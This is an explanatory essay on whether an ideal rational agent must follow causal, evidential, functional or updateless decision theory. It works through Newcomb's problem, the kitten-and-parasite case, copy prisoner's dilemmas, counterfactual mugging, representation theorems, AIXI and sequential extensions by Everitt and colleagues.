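# Does an ideal rational agent have to follow one particular decision theory?

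## What do the rival decision theories say, and where do they disagree?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. Most people who use it start from the same few notions. An agent's credence in a proposition is how strongly it believes that proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

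Suppose a traveller has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. Carrying an umbrella gives her a utility of 8 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home gives her 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying it has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she takes the umbrella.

On the usual description, an ideal agent has credences that obey the laws of probability, and it updates them correctly when new evidence arrives. Its preferences are consistent, so a utility function can represent them, and it always takes an option with the highest expected utility. No person or machine meets this standard. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that the ideal is still worth studying, because someone who cannot state what the best decision would be in theory is probably not ready to build a system that looks for good decisions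 in practice.

The usual description is ambiguous, though. To calculate expected utility, the agent needs the probability of each outcome *if it takes the option*, and that phrase can be read in more than one way. The readings agree in the traveller's case, because taking her umbrella neither affects the weather nor tells her anything about it. They can differ when an act is evidence about something it does not influence. Causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory (CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT) are rival ways of resolving the ambiguity. The question is whether an ideal agent must follow a particular one of them. The definition of an ideal agent might already require this, or agents that follow the other theories might lose money, rewrite themselves or fail to survive training. It is also possible that several of the theories are stable and the choice between them is only a matter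 of taste.

### Two readings of "if it takes the option"

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, connect the disagreement between the two theories to the agent's place in the world. A dualistic agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its chosen actions. A chess program is roughly dualistic, and so is AIXI, Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent. In a dualistic problem, it is usually clear how likely each outcome is under each action, so the agent only has to average the outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. A fact it cannot see, which the paper calls the hidden state, may influence both what the agent does and what it receives. The agent's action can then change the world and also be evidence about it.

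Causal decision theory counts only the first role. It ranks an act *a* by

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and U(o) is the utility of each. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate do(a), one finds the agent's action in the diagram, erases every arrow that points into it, sets the action to *a*, and follows the arrows that lead out of it. Whatever would normally have led the agent to do *a* drops out of the calculation. A barometer shows why this matters. Seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not, since the push cuts the needle's usual tie to the air pressure.

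Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

In evidential decision theory, the agent evaluates an act by asking what it would expect if it learned that it had done it. The agent counts everything the act indicates, including things the act does not cause.

Both theories use the same probability for an outcome given the hidden state *s* and the act, P(o | s, a), but they weight the states differently. CDT weights each state by P(s), the agent's credence in it before considering the act. EDT weights it by P(s | a), the credence the agent would have after learning of the act. The theories can disagree only when the act carries information about a state it does not cause, so that P(s | a) differs from P(s). Decisions with this feature are called Newcomb-like problems.

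Both formulas have gaps. EDT can evaluate an act only if its probability is above zero, because an agent cannot condition on an event it is certain will not happen. EDT can also misjudge an act whose probability is tiny. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays scrambled its circuits. Given that the agent takes the best option, its circuits are probably damaged, so EDT rates that option as bad.

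CDT requires someone to choose a causal diagram. A detailed enough description of the world contains a great many transistors or neurons, with no single item marked "the agent's action". Everitt and colleagues point out that a modeller can also often choose whether to treat an uncertain matter as a hidden state that is already fixed or as chance that operates later. This choice can change CDT's answer but not EDT's. If the model has only one hidden state, with probability 1, CDT and one-step EDT become the same rule.

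### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

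| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility equals dollars. An EDT agent reasons that the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if it one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
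- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So it takes one box. A CDT agent starts from its credence that the box is full, say one half, which its present choice cannot change.

- One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. According to the dominance argument, the money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and in either case the second box adds $1,000. Two-boxing therefore comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, so the even prior doesn't affect the result. One-boxers reply that people who follow this reasoning nearly always find the opaque box empty.

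EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose the opaque box can contain a million dollars, the transparent box contains a thousand, and the predictor is right with probability *q*. EDT then values one-boxing at 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing at 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so one-boxing has the higher value when *q* exceeds 0.5005.

The structure may therefore be fairly common, even though the boxes are fanciful. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether a worker is trustworthy and spouses who guess whether a partner will be faithful. They add that a predictor with access to an AI system's source code could be much more accurate than either. *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer's review of a book of essays with that title, lists monetary policy and first-past-the-post elections as other possible real cases. In each case, someone acts on a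 forecast of a choice, and the choice is evidence of what the forecast was.

### The smoking lesion and the kitten

Newcomb's problem makes EDT look sensible to anyone who wants the million, but an older medical example makes it look mistaken. Suppose that smoking did not cause cancer, and that a lesion caused both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Someone who enjoys smoking would then lose a pleasure by quitting, without lowering their risk of cancer. But smoking would still be evidence of the lesion, so a simple application of EDT implies that they should quit.

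Everitt and colleagues prefer a version without the false medicine. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats. The agent is holding a kitten and must decide whether to pet it. Half of agents carry the parasite, and 80% of carriers pet the kitten, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of -10.

By Bayes' rule, an agent that pets the kitten has the parasite with probability 0.8, and one that refrains has it with probability 0.2. Under EDT, petting therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining has 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the agent refrains. Under CDT, the probability of infection stays at 0.5 whether or not the agent pets the kitten. Petting then has an expected value of 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and refraining has 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5, so the agent pets the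 kitten.

Most people side with CDT here. An agent that refrains is just as ill as it would have been otherwise, and it misses something pleasant. The philosopher David Lewis called such conduct "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the phrase has been associated with EDT ever since.

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed an evidentialist answer in the 1980s. The figures of 80% and 20% describe hosts in general. If the parasite works by producing an urge to pet cats, an agent that can tell whether it feels the urge already has the good or bad news. Petting the kitten then gives it no further evidence, so P(s | a) equals P(s), and EDT recommends petting after all. This answer requires the agent to know its own inclinations well. It also must not change what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, or EDT would lose its reason to one-box. It may meet that condition, because a good predictor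 can foresee the deliberation itself, and the agent need not notice any feeling beforehand that reveals the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein grant that self-knowledge may rescue EDT in many cases, but they argue that it does not help in others.

Everitt and colleagues hold that the agent should take one box and also pet the kitten. By this standard, when the theories are applied directly, CDT gets only the kitten case right and EDT only the boxes. Someone committed to taking both boxes will reject the standard.

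### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The theories can disagree even when no predictor is involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is its copy.

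A CDT agent assumes that its own move does not affect the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both copies defect and each gets 1. An EDT agent reasons that its own move reveals the copy's, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

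EDT can favour cooperation even if the copy is imperfect, although this case requires a closer match than Newcomb's problem does. If the two players choose alike with probability *q*, EDT values cooperation at 2*q* and defection at 3 − 2*q*, so it favours cooperation when *q* is above 0.75. When *q* is 0.9, the values are 1.8 and 1.2.

The two programs in this example make the same move because they are the same computation, just as two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum. A causal diagram misses this connection because neither program acts on the other. When the CDT agent imagines defecting against a copy that cooperates, it imagines something that cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein regard that as the error in its reasoning. Defenders of CDT see no error, because the agent controls only its own move and defecting earns an extra point whatever the copy does.

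The dispute is partly about what the agent is choosing. Suppose a programmer could alter only one of the programs after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein agree that this programmer should make that program defect. A programmer who is writing the code that both will run should make it cooperate. CDT treats the agent's decision like the first programmer's, while its critics think the second programmer's is the better model.

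### The counterfactual mugging, and choosing a policy

Functional and updateless decision theory both adopt the second programmer's point of view. The counterfactual mugging, proposed by Vladimir Nesov in 2009, best shows what they add. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You know these rules. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

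A CDT agent refuses because paying would only cause it to lose $100. An ordinary EDT agent also refuses. Paying would be evidence that it is the kind of agent that gets $10,000 on heads, but it already knows that the coin did not land heads, so this evidence does not raise the expected value of paying. Before the toss, however, with a predictor that makes no mistakes, being disposed to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being disposed to refuse had an expected value of zero. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, the disposition to pay has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above 0.505.

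Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The theory replaces do(act) with something like do(my procedure gives this output). In the mugging, your procedure gives the same answer to the request for $100 in your own head after tails and in the predictor's model of you.

That is not quite enough to make the agent pay. If it updates fully on the coin having landed tails, it gives the heads branch a probability of zero, so its influence over a forecast in that branch has no value. Followers of timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, update in this way and refuse to pay. FDT, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published later, treats "the coin landed tails and the predictor is asking" as an input to the decision procedure. It evaluates the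 possible outputs using the prior probabilities, which still include the heads branch, so its followers pay.

The central principle of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, is to follow the policy that looked best before the present evidence came in. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every situation the agent might observe. An agent that chooses policies picks the whole plan first and uses its observations only to look up which part applies, whereas an agent that chooses acts waits until it has seen something, revises its credences and then picks the act that looks best. The two approaches give the same results in most of life, because the best plan is usually to do what will look best at the time. They can differ when someone else responds to the plan itself or to a prediction of it.

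This difference affects EDT as well as CDT. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before it chooses. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. By their figures for a 99% accurate predictor, looking and then two-boxing has an expected value of $501,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing without looking. So the agent refuses to look, although looking is free. If it conditions on its entire policy, the plan "look, then take one box whatever is there" is also worth $990,000, but the agent knows that it would drop the plan once it looked. A UDT agent could look and keep to the plan.

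CDT agents can also see the value of a plan if they consider it early enough. Before the predictor makes its forecast, Everitt and colleagues offer a CDT agent a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The agent pays $300,000 to sign because it would then net $700,000, more than the $501,000 it expects otherwise. It would have a similar reason to rewrite its own decision procedure if it could.

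Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies is the more powerful method. An agent that selects policies can always adopt the plan of responding to each observation as it comes, whereas an agent that responds to each observation separately cannot always carry out the best plan. This is correct about the value of plans judged before the coin is flipped. But a person who has just watched it land tails will certainly lose $100 by paying, and the $4,950 is the expected gain she calculated before she knew the result. The hardest part of defending UDT is explaining why that earlier calculation should still bind her, and people who find CDT or EDT natural tend to reject the argument at this point.

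FDT and UDT therefore contain two separate ideas. One concerns what varies with the choice: the act's effects, everything the act indicates, or every instance of the procedure. The other concerns when the agent does the evaluating. The ideas can be combined differently, and Soares and Fallenstein discuss an updateless version of CDT, which picks policies but still treats a forecast based on an old copy of its code as beyond its control. On the four problems so far, the standard versions come out like this:

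| | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Kitten and parasite | Pet | Refrain, unless the agent knows its own urges | Pet | Pet |
| Dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

FDT and UDT permit petting because the parasite does not run or predict anyone's decision procedure, so changing the procedure's output would not change whether the agent is infected. They therefore give the pair of answers that Everitt and colleagues wanted.

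FDT and UDT rely on supposing that a program gives a different output from the one it actually gives, a notion that nobody had made precise when these papers appeared. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program in fact defects, an agent that supposes it cooperated has to reason about a mathematical falsehood, and it is unclear what else would have to change along with it. Soares and Fallenstein sketch diagrams with logical links beside the causal ones, but they concede that it is not clear how to draw those links or how a change should spread along them. The formulas for FDT and UDT therefore contain a term that still needs a theory, while those for CDT and EDT are exact, at least once someone supplies the model.

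### Who holds which view

Richard Jeffrey wrote the classic statement of EDT, and Arif Ahmed is its best-known living defender. CDT grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and Brian Skyrms, and James Joyce later wrote a book-length account of its foundations. Soares and Fallenstein, who do not accept CDT, call it the academic standard and note that statistics, economics and game theory use it under other names. FDT and UDT come mainly from researchers outside philosophy departments, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Dai, but academic philosophers have developed related ideas. Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the idea of intervening on the decision procedure, and David Gauthier had earlier argued for choosing by policy.

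Philosophers as a whole have no settled view of Newcomb's problem. In the latest figures, from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes and 31% toward taking one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Almost all the rest were undecided or gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

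Specialists are much less divided. The forum post *2020 philpapers survey results* reports that among 48 decision theorists, about 35 (73%) favoured two boxes and 10 (21%) favoured one, though the sample is small. This could mean that two-boxing holds up best under close study. It could also reflect who goes into the field and what their teachers believed. Amateurs have leaned the other way. When Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in the 1970s, 483 of the 652 readers who wrote in said they would take one box.

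Choosing two boxes nearly amounts to endorsing CDT, but a respondent who chose one box could follow EDT, FDT or UDT. The survey did not ask about the kitten or coin cases, which would help tell those three apart.

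## Does the definition of an ideal agent already settle the matter?

The usual definition of an ideal agent does not choose between the decision theories, because it leaves out something that each of them supplies. Everitt and colleagues write the definition in a form they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage. The agent should take the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P_a(e) × u(e),

where *e* runs over the possible percepts (whatever the agent may receive from the world after acting) and u(e) is the utility of each. P_a is a probability distribution over percepts, one for each act, and the formula does not say where it comes from. If P_a(e) is the conditional probability P(e | a), the formula is EDT. If P_a(e) is P(e | do(a)), it is CDT. Both agents maximise expected utility.

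Decision theorists often use a representation theorem to derive expected utility from coherent preferences. Such a theorem lists axioms, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and proves that anyone whose preferences obey them chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some set of credences and utilities. The definition of an ideal agent would settle the matter if coherence also fixed how those credences should vary with the act, but the best-known theorems, by Savage, by Ethan Bolker for Richard Jeffrey's theory, and by James Joyce, start from different axioms and support different theories.

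### Savage: acts as functions from states to outcomes

Savage's theorem, published in 1954, separates what the agent cares about (outcomes) from what she is uncertain about and cannot control (states). An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If her preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over states, and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point, such that she ranks each act *f* by

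U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

The formula looks causal because it uses the same weights P(s) for every act, but whether it is causal depends on what the modeller counts as a state.

The central axiom is the Sure-Thing Principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, that shared outcome should make no difference to which act is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that this is reasonable only if the acts are probabilistically independent of the states. Suppose two acts both bring a valuable prize unless event E occurs, and one of them makes E less likely. The shared prize is then a good reason to prefer that act. A smoker deciding whether to quit therefore cannot use her lifespan as the state, since smoking shortens lives. She has to use something like how her body tends to react to smoke. This is awkward for Savage, who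 wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences, because the modeller must already know which states the agent believes are independent of her acts before applying the axioms.

In Newcomb's problem, the kind of independence decides the answer. The usual table has one column for a full box and one for an empty box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an equally accurate table with different columns:

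| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With a 99% accurate predictor, Savage's formula gives the same values as EDT when applied to this table, and one-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing. When applied to the usual table, the formula gives the same values as CDT, and two-boxing's expected value is $1,000 higher.

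The accuracy of the prediction is probabilistically independent of the act, but the contents of the box are not. A modeller who requires probabilistic independence must therefore use the new table, and the agent one-boxes. Because the prediction has already been made, the act has no causal effect on the contents of the box, but it does make the prediction right or wrong. A modeller who requires causal independence must therefore use the usual table, and the agent two-boxes. Savage's axioms hold in each table taken by itself.

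Allan Gibbard chose causal independence and added two conditions to Savage's axioms, as Joyce (1999) recounts in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. The agent must be certain what each act would bring about in each state, in every respect she cares about, and certain that the state would be the same whatever she did. Savage's expected utility then equals that of causal decision theory. Both conditions concern the agent's beliefs about what would happen, so the causal content comes from these conditions, not from the consistency of her preferences.

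Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes, including nonsensical ones. This problem matters more for an embedded agent. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome and "it is cold" is a state, some act must produce that outcome in that state, and the agent has to rank that act.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: acts as propositions

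Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, drops the division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent has beliefs and desires about propositions, and "I take both boxes" is a proposition just as "it rains" is. The desirability of a proposition *p* is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given *p*:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

When *p* describes an act, this is EDT's formula. The probabilities are already conditional on the act, so the modeller need not find states that are independent of the act, and Jeffrey does not need the Sure-Thing Principle.

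The mathematician Bolker proved the matching representation theorem. Its distinctive axiom, Averaging, requires that if *p* and *q* cannot both be true, "*p* or *q*" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. For example, someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "one or the other" between the two. A second axiom, Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it", tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose an agent finds *p* and *q* equally desirable and is also indifferent between "*p* or *r*" and "*q* or *r*", where *r* is better or worse than both and excludes both. This suggests that she finds *p* and *q* equally likely, so she should remain indifferent when any other such proposition replaces *r*.

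The theorem constrains an agent's probabilities less than Savage's does. The same preferences can match two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices dislike this. Joyce thinks it is right, because we should not expect preferences alone to determine what someone believes.

Bolker's theorem, which seems to derive EDT from coherence, rests on axioms about how an agent ranks propositions in general, most of which are not acts. The ranking describes which propositions the agent would be gladder to learn, whether they concern sunshine and rain or taking one box and taking two. A causal decision theorist can accept this as an account of desire and still deny that she should perform whichever act would be the best news. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) goes further and argues that nobody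 can formulate CDT adequately without Jeffrey's theory as its account of rational desire.

The forum essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes a related distinction between a framework, which represents an agent's beliefs and desires, and a rule, which tells the agent what to choose. It favours Jeffrey's framework for embedded agents because the agent can have credences about its own acts and thoughts, and never has to rank things it considers impossible. The essay adds that this framework is compatible with several rules, including causal ones. One of its authors also thinks the framework needs some addition to represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something, which is the notion a causal rule depends on.

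### Joyce: one theorem for both theories

Joyce wanted to show that CDT has as good a foundation as EDT, and he proved a theorem that serves both. It starts from what an agent believes and prefers under a supposition. Write P(X ‖ A) for the agent's credence in X when it supposes that A is true. Joyce places three conditions on this function:

- Under any supposition, credences obey the laws of probability.
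- A is certain under the supposition that A.
- P(X ‖ A) is at least as large as P(X and A), so that supposing A never takes probability away from possibilities in which A already holds.

The axioms also require that the agent's attitudes under each supposition satisfy a version of Bolker's axioms, and that its basic desires stay the same across suppositions. Joyce proves that such an agent's rankings fix exactly one supposition function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. The value of an act is its expected utility under the supposition that the agent performs it.

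Newcomb's problem shows how much room this leaves. Suppose an agent thinks itself equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Its credences are then:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Takes two boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Now the agent supposes that it takes one box. It could discard the bottom row and scale up the top row until it sums to 1. This is ordinary conditional probability, and it makes the probability that the box is full 0.99. Or the agent could move each number in the bottom row to the cell above, reasoning that the nearest possibility in which it takes one box is one where the contents are the same. Philosophers call this imaging, and it makes the probability that the box is full 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. The first method leads to EDT and the second to CDT. Both results satisfy the three conditions, and so would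 any other probability from 0.495 to 0.995.

Joyce has to add a condition to get a single theory from the theorem. For EDT, supposing something must preserve the relative likelihoods of the possibilities that remain. For CDT, credences under a supposition must follow the agent's beliefs about what *would* happen if the supposition were true. Joyce concludes that the theories disagree only about the epistemic standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts, not about value.

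Joyce's approach also helps EDT with acts that the agent is certain not to perform, which Jeffrey's formula cannot compare. Joyce suggests using Rényi–Popper measures, a generalisation of conditional probability that can assign definite values even when the condition has probability zero. The agent can then rank one such act as better news than another. However, something beyond the agent's ordinary credences must determine those values.

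Representation theorems also do not guarantee that an agent with consistent preferences acts on its actual beliefs, let alone on the right kind of conditional belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a muddled gambler who believes that a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads but bets as if the chance were 60%. If the bets are consistent with one another, a theorem will still represent the gambler as maximising expected utility.

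Other philosophers have looked for an extra requirement that only one theory can meet. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Bacon (2022) proves that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, and Nielsen (2024) proves that only CDT respects the value of information. Nielsen's result fits the example of the EDT agent that declines a free look into the opaque box. An evidentialist can answer that the look is not really free, because it will change the agent's choice and the predictor has probably foreseen that. Bacon takes the expectation of actual value to be the basic guide to action, which an evidentialist need not accept. Either requirement may be a good one, but it would have to be added to the definition of an ideal agent, and the dispute would then be about whether to add it.

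### Why AIXI hides the gap

AIXI seems to need no such addition. Hutter defined it completely without mentioning causes or evidence. AIXI considers every program that could serve as an environment, taking the agent's actions as input and giving percepts, including rewards, as output. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so shorter programs count for more. It discards the programs that would have produced different percepts from those it has seen. Then it chooses the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward over the remaining programs.

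The programs take actions only as inputs and don't predict them, so AIXI never changes a program's weight because of the action it is considering. In the notation for hidden states, with *s* as the unknown program, P(s | a) equals P(s) by construction. Conditioning on the action therefore gives the same distribution over percepts as intervening on it, and P_a is the distribution of the programs' outputs when they receive *a*.

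In this setup, an action can be evidence only about its effects, so the model can represent a non-causal correlation only as an effect of the action. Suppose AIXI has played many rounds of Newcomb's problem, and a million dollars has nearly always followed one-boxing. The short programs that fit this record pay out a million when their input is "one box". AIXI would therefore expect the million and take one box, without representing a predictor or a forecast. An evidentialist may count this as a success, and a causal theorist may say that AIXI has mistaken a sign for a cause, but AIXI's definition favours neither description. Later proposals for embedded agents remove the separation between agent and environment and let the agent's model predict its own actions too.

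### Adding a hidden state

Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the difference can appear over many steps. At each step the agent acts and receives a percept. Write *h* for the history so far, meaning all past actions and percepts. The hidden state *s* may influence every action and every percept. In the causal graph, arrows run from *s* to all of them, and from each action and percept to everything later. The agent's model therefore has three ingredients:

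- P(s), the probability of each hidden state.
- P(a | s, h), the probability that the agent itself does *a*, given the state and the history.
- P(e | s, h, a), the probability of the next percept.

AIXI has no counterpart to the second ingredient, which allows a model to represent, for example, that agents with a parasite tend to pet kittens.

EDT requires the model to give every action some positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because the model describes what the agent believes about itself, and the environment might interfere and make the agent do something it did not plan.

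The agent lives for a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise its total utility. It evaluates a policy by working backwards from the last step. The policy must also be time-consistent, which means that at every history it prescribes the act that the agent will then consider best.

All three of their decision theories value an act by the same recursive formula:

V(h, a) = Σ P_a(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

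where the last term is the value of continuing with the policy after *a* and *e*. They differ only in P_a.

| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, and the rest of the policy) |
| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

The action-evidential agent treats its next act as evidence. The policy-evidential agent also treats everything it would do later under its plan as evidence. It asks, in the paper's words, about "the kind of agent I am". The two agents agree when only one decision remains.

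Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent, which conditions on its whole policy, could not in most cases make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly improbable if it rained. Once the rain came, the improbable act would usually not be the best one, so the plan would not be time-consistent.

The causal theory does not divide in this way. Everitt and colleagues' Proposition 7 shows that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probability for the next percept as intervening on the next act alone. Each intervention erases the arrows that lead into an action, so a planned future act carries no news about the hidden state. The arrows that lead out of it point only to later events. When the agent calculates the probability of the next percept, it sums over everything that could happen afterwards, and those probabilities add up to 1 and drop out. What remains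 is

Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a),

with the sum over hidden states, and the rest of the policy does not appear in it.

None of the three theories is updateless, because each conditions on the history. The causal agent conditions on its own past acts too, so it will pet a kitten today without treating that as a sign of infection, and tomorrow it will conclude that it is probably infected because it petted the kitten.

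### The kitten and the doctor

A longer version of the kitten problem distinguishes the two evidential agents. Half of agents carry the parasite, which lowers a carrier's payoff by 10. The agent can first see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. If the agent skips the doctor, it is sure to meet a kitten if healthy, but meets one with probability only 0.2 if it carries the parasite. As before, carriers pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy agents 20%, and petting is worth 1.

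We can start with the second decision, whether to pet the kitten. Among agents that skip the doctor, a fraction 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 are carriers that meet a kitten and refrain, and 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 are healthy agents that do the same. An agent that refrains is infected with probability 0.02/0.42, or 1/21, and has an expected utility of about −0.48. An agent that pets the kitten is infected with probability 4/9 and has an expected utility of about −3.4, so both evidential agents would refrain.

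At the first decision, the action-evidential agent considers only the evidence that skipping the doctor provides. Skipping is no evidence of being a carrier, since carriers and healthy agents are equally likely to skip. The agent therefore assigns probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to being ill and meeting no kitten, and 0.6 to meeting one. Skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −4.3. Going is worth −4, so the agent goes.

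The policy-evidential agent conditions on the plan "skip the doctor, and refrain if there is a kitten". In the paper's model, this lowers the probability of being ill without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31, about 0.32. The plan is then worth about −3.5, and the agent stays at home because of what it would do with a kitten it has not met.

The causal agent would pet the kitten if it met one. In that case it is infected with probability 1/6, so petting has an expected value of −10/6 + 1, or about −0.67. Skipping the doctor therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.67) = −4.4, so the causal agent also sees the doctor.

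The policy-evidential result is fragile. The formalism makes every agent act twice, so a carrier that meets no kitten still has an idle second move, "yes" or "no". The model gives each a probability of one half, and the plan requires "no". Conditioning on the plan therefore removes half of the carriers that met no kitten, which is why the plan is good news. If the idle "no" were almost certain, the plan would be worth about −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent would also see the doctor. The plan would then be slightly bad news, because the agents it excludes, those that meet a kitten and pet it, include a few more healthy agents than carriers.

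A modeller could also treat the inclination to pet kittens as a fixed trait, which 80% of carriers and 20% of healthy agents have whether or not they ever meet a kitten. An agent with a firm plan to refrain would then have only a 0.2 probability of infection, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. So the evidence that a plan provides depends on how the model treats acts in situations that may never arise. The example still shows that the two evidential definitions differ, since the same plan in the same model has a different value under each. It is weaker as a prediction of what a policy-evidential agent would do about a real parasite.

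Everitt and colleagues programmed the three theories and ran them on five problems. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a contract, the agent can pay beforehand to be fined for two-boxing.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Decline, one box | Decline, one box | Sign, one box |
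| Newcomb with a look inside | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
| Kitten | Refrain | Refrain | Pet |
| Kitten and doctor | See the doctor, refrain | Skip the doctor, refrain | See the doctor, pet |

### What counts as hidden

Proposition 10 in the same paper extends the one-step comparison of CDT and EDT to whole histories. Given a history h and an action a, the action-evidential agent weights each hidden state s by P(s | h, a) and the causal agent by P(s | h), so they still differ only if the action is evidence about the state. The policy-evidential agent uses P(s | h, policy), and the policy also affects the probability it gives to the next percept within each state. It can disagree with the other two even when the hidden state is known, because a planned response to a percept may be evidence about whether that percept will come.

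Proposition 10 also explains why CDT's answer can depend on what the modeller treats as hidden. The usual model of Newcomb's problem has "full" and "empty" as hidden states. A second model replaces them with a single hidden state of probability 1 and lets chance settle the payoff after the agent acts. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, and two-boxing yields $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. The observable probabilities, of acts and of percepts given acts, are the same in both models. The evidential agents calculate from those probabilities alone, so they still take one box. The causal agent no longer has alternative hidden states to hold fixed, so it gives each option the same value as EDT does and also takes one box. The same change to the kitten problem makes the causal agent refrain from petting.

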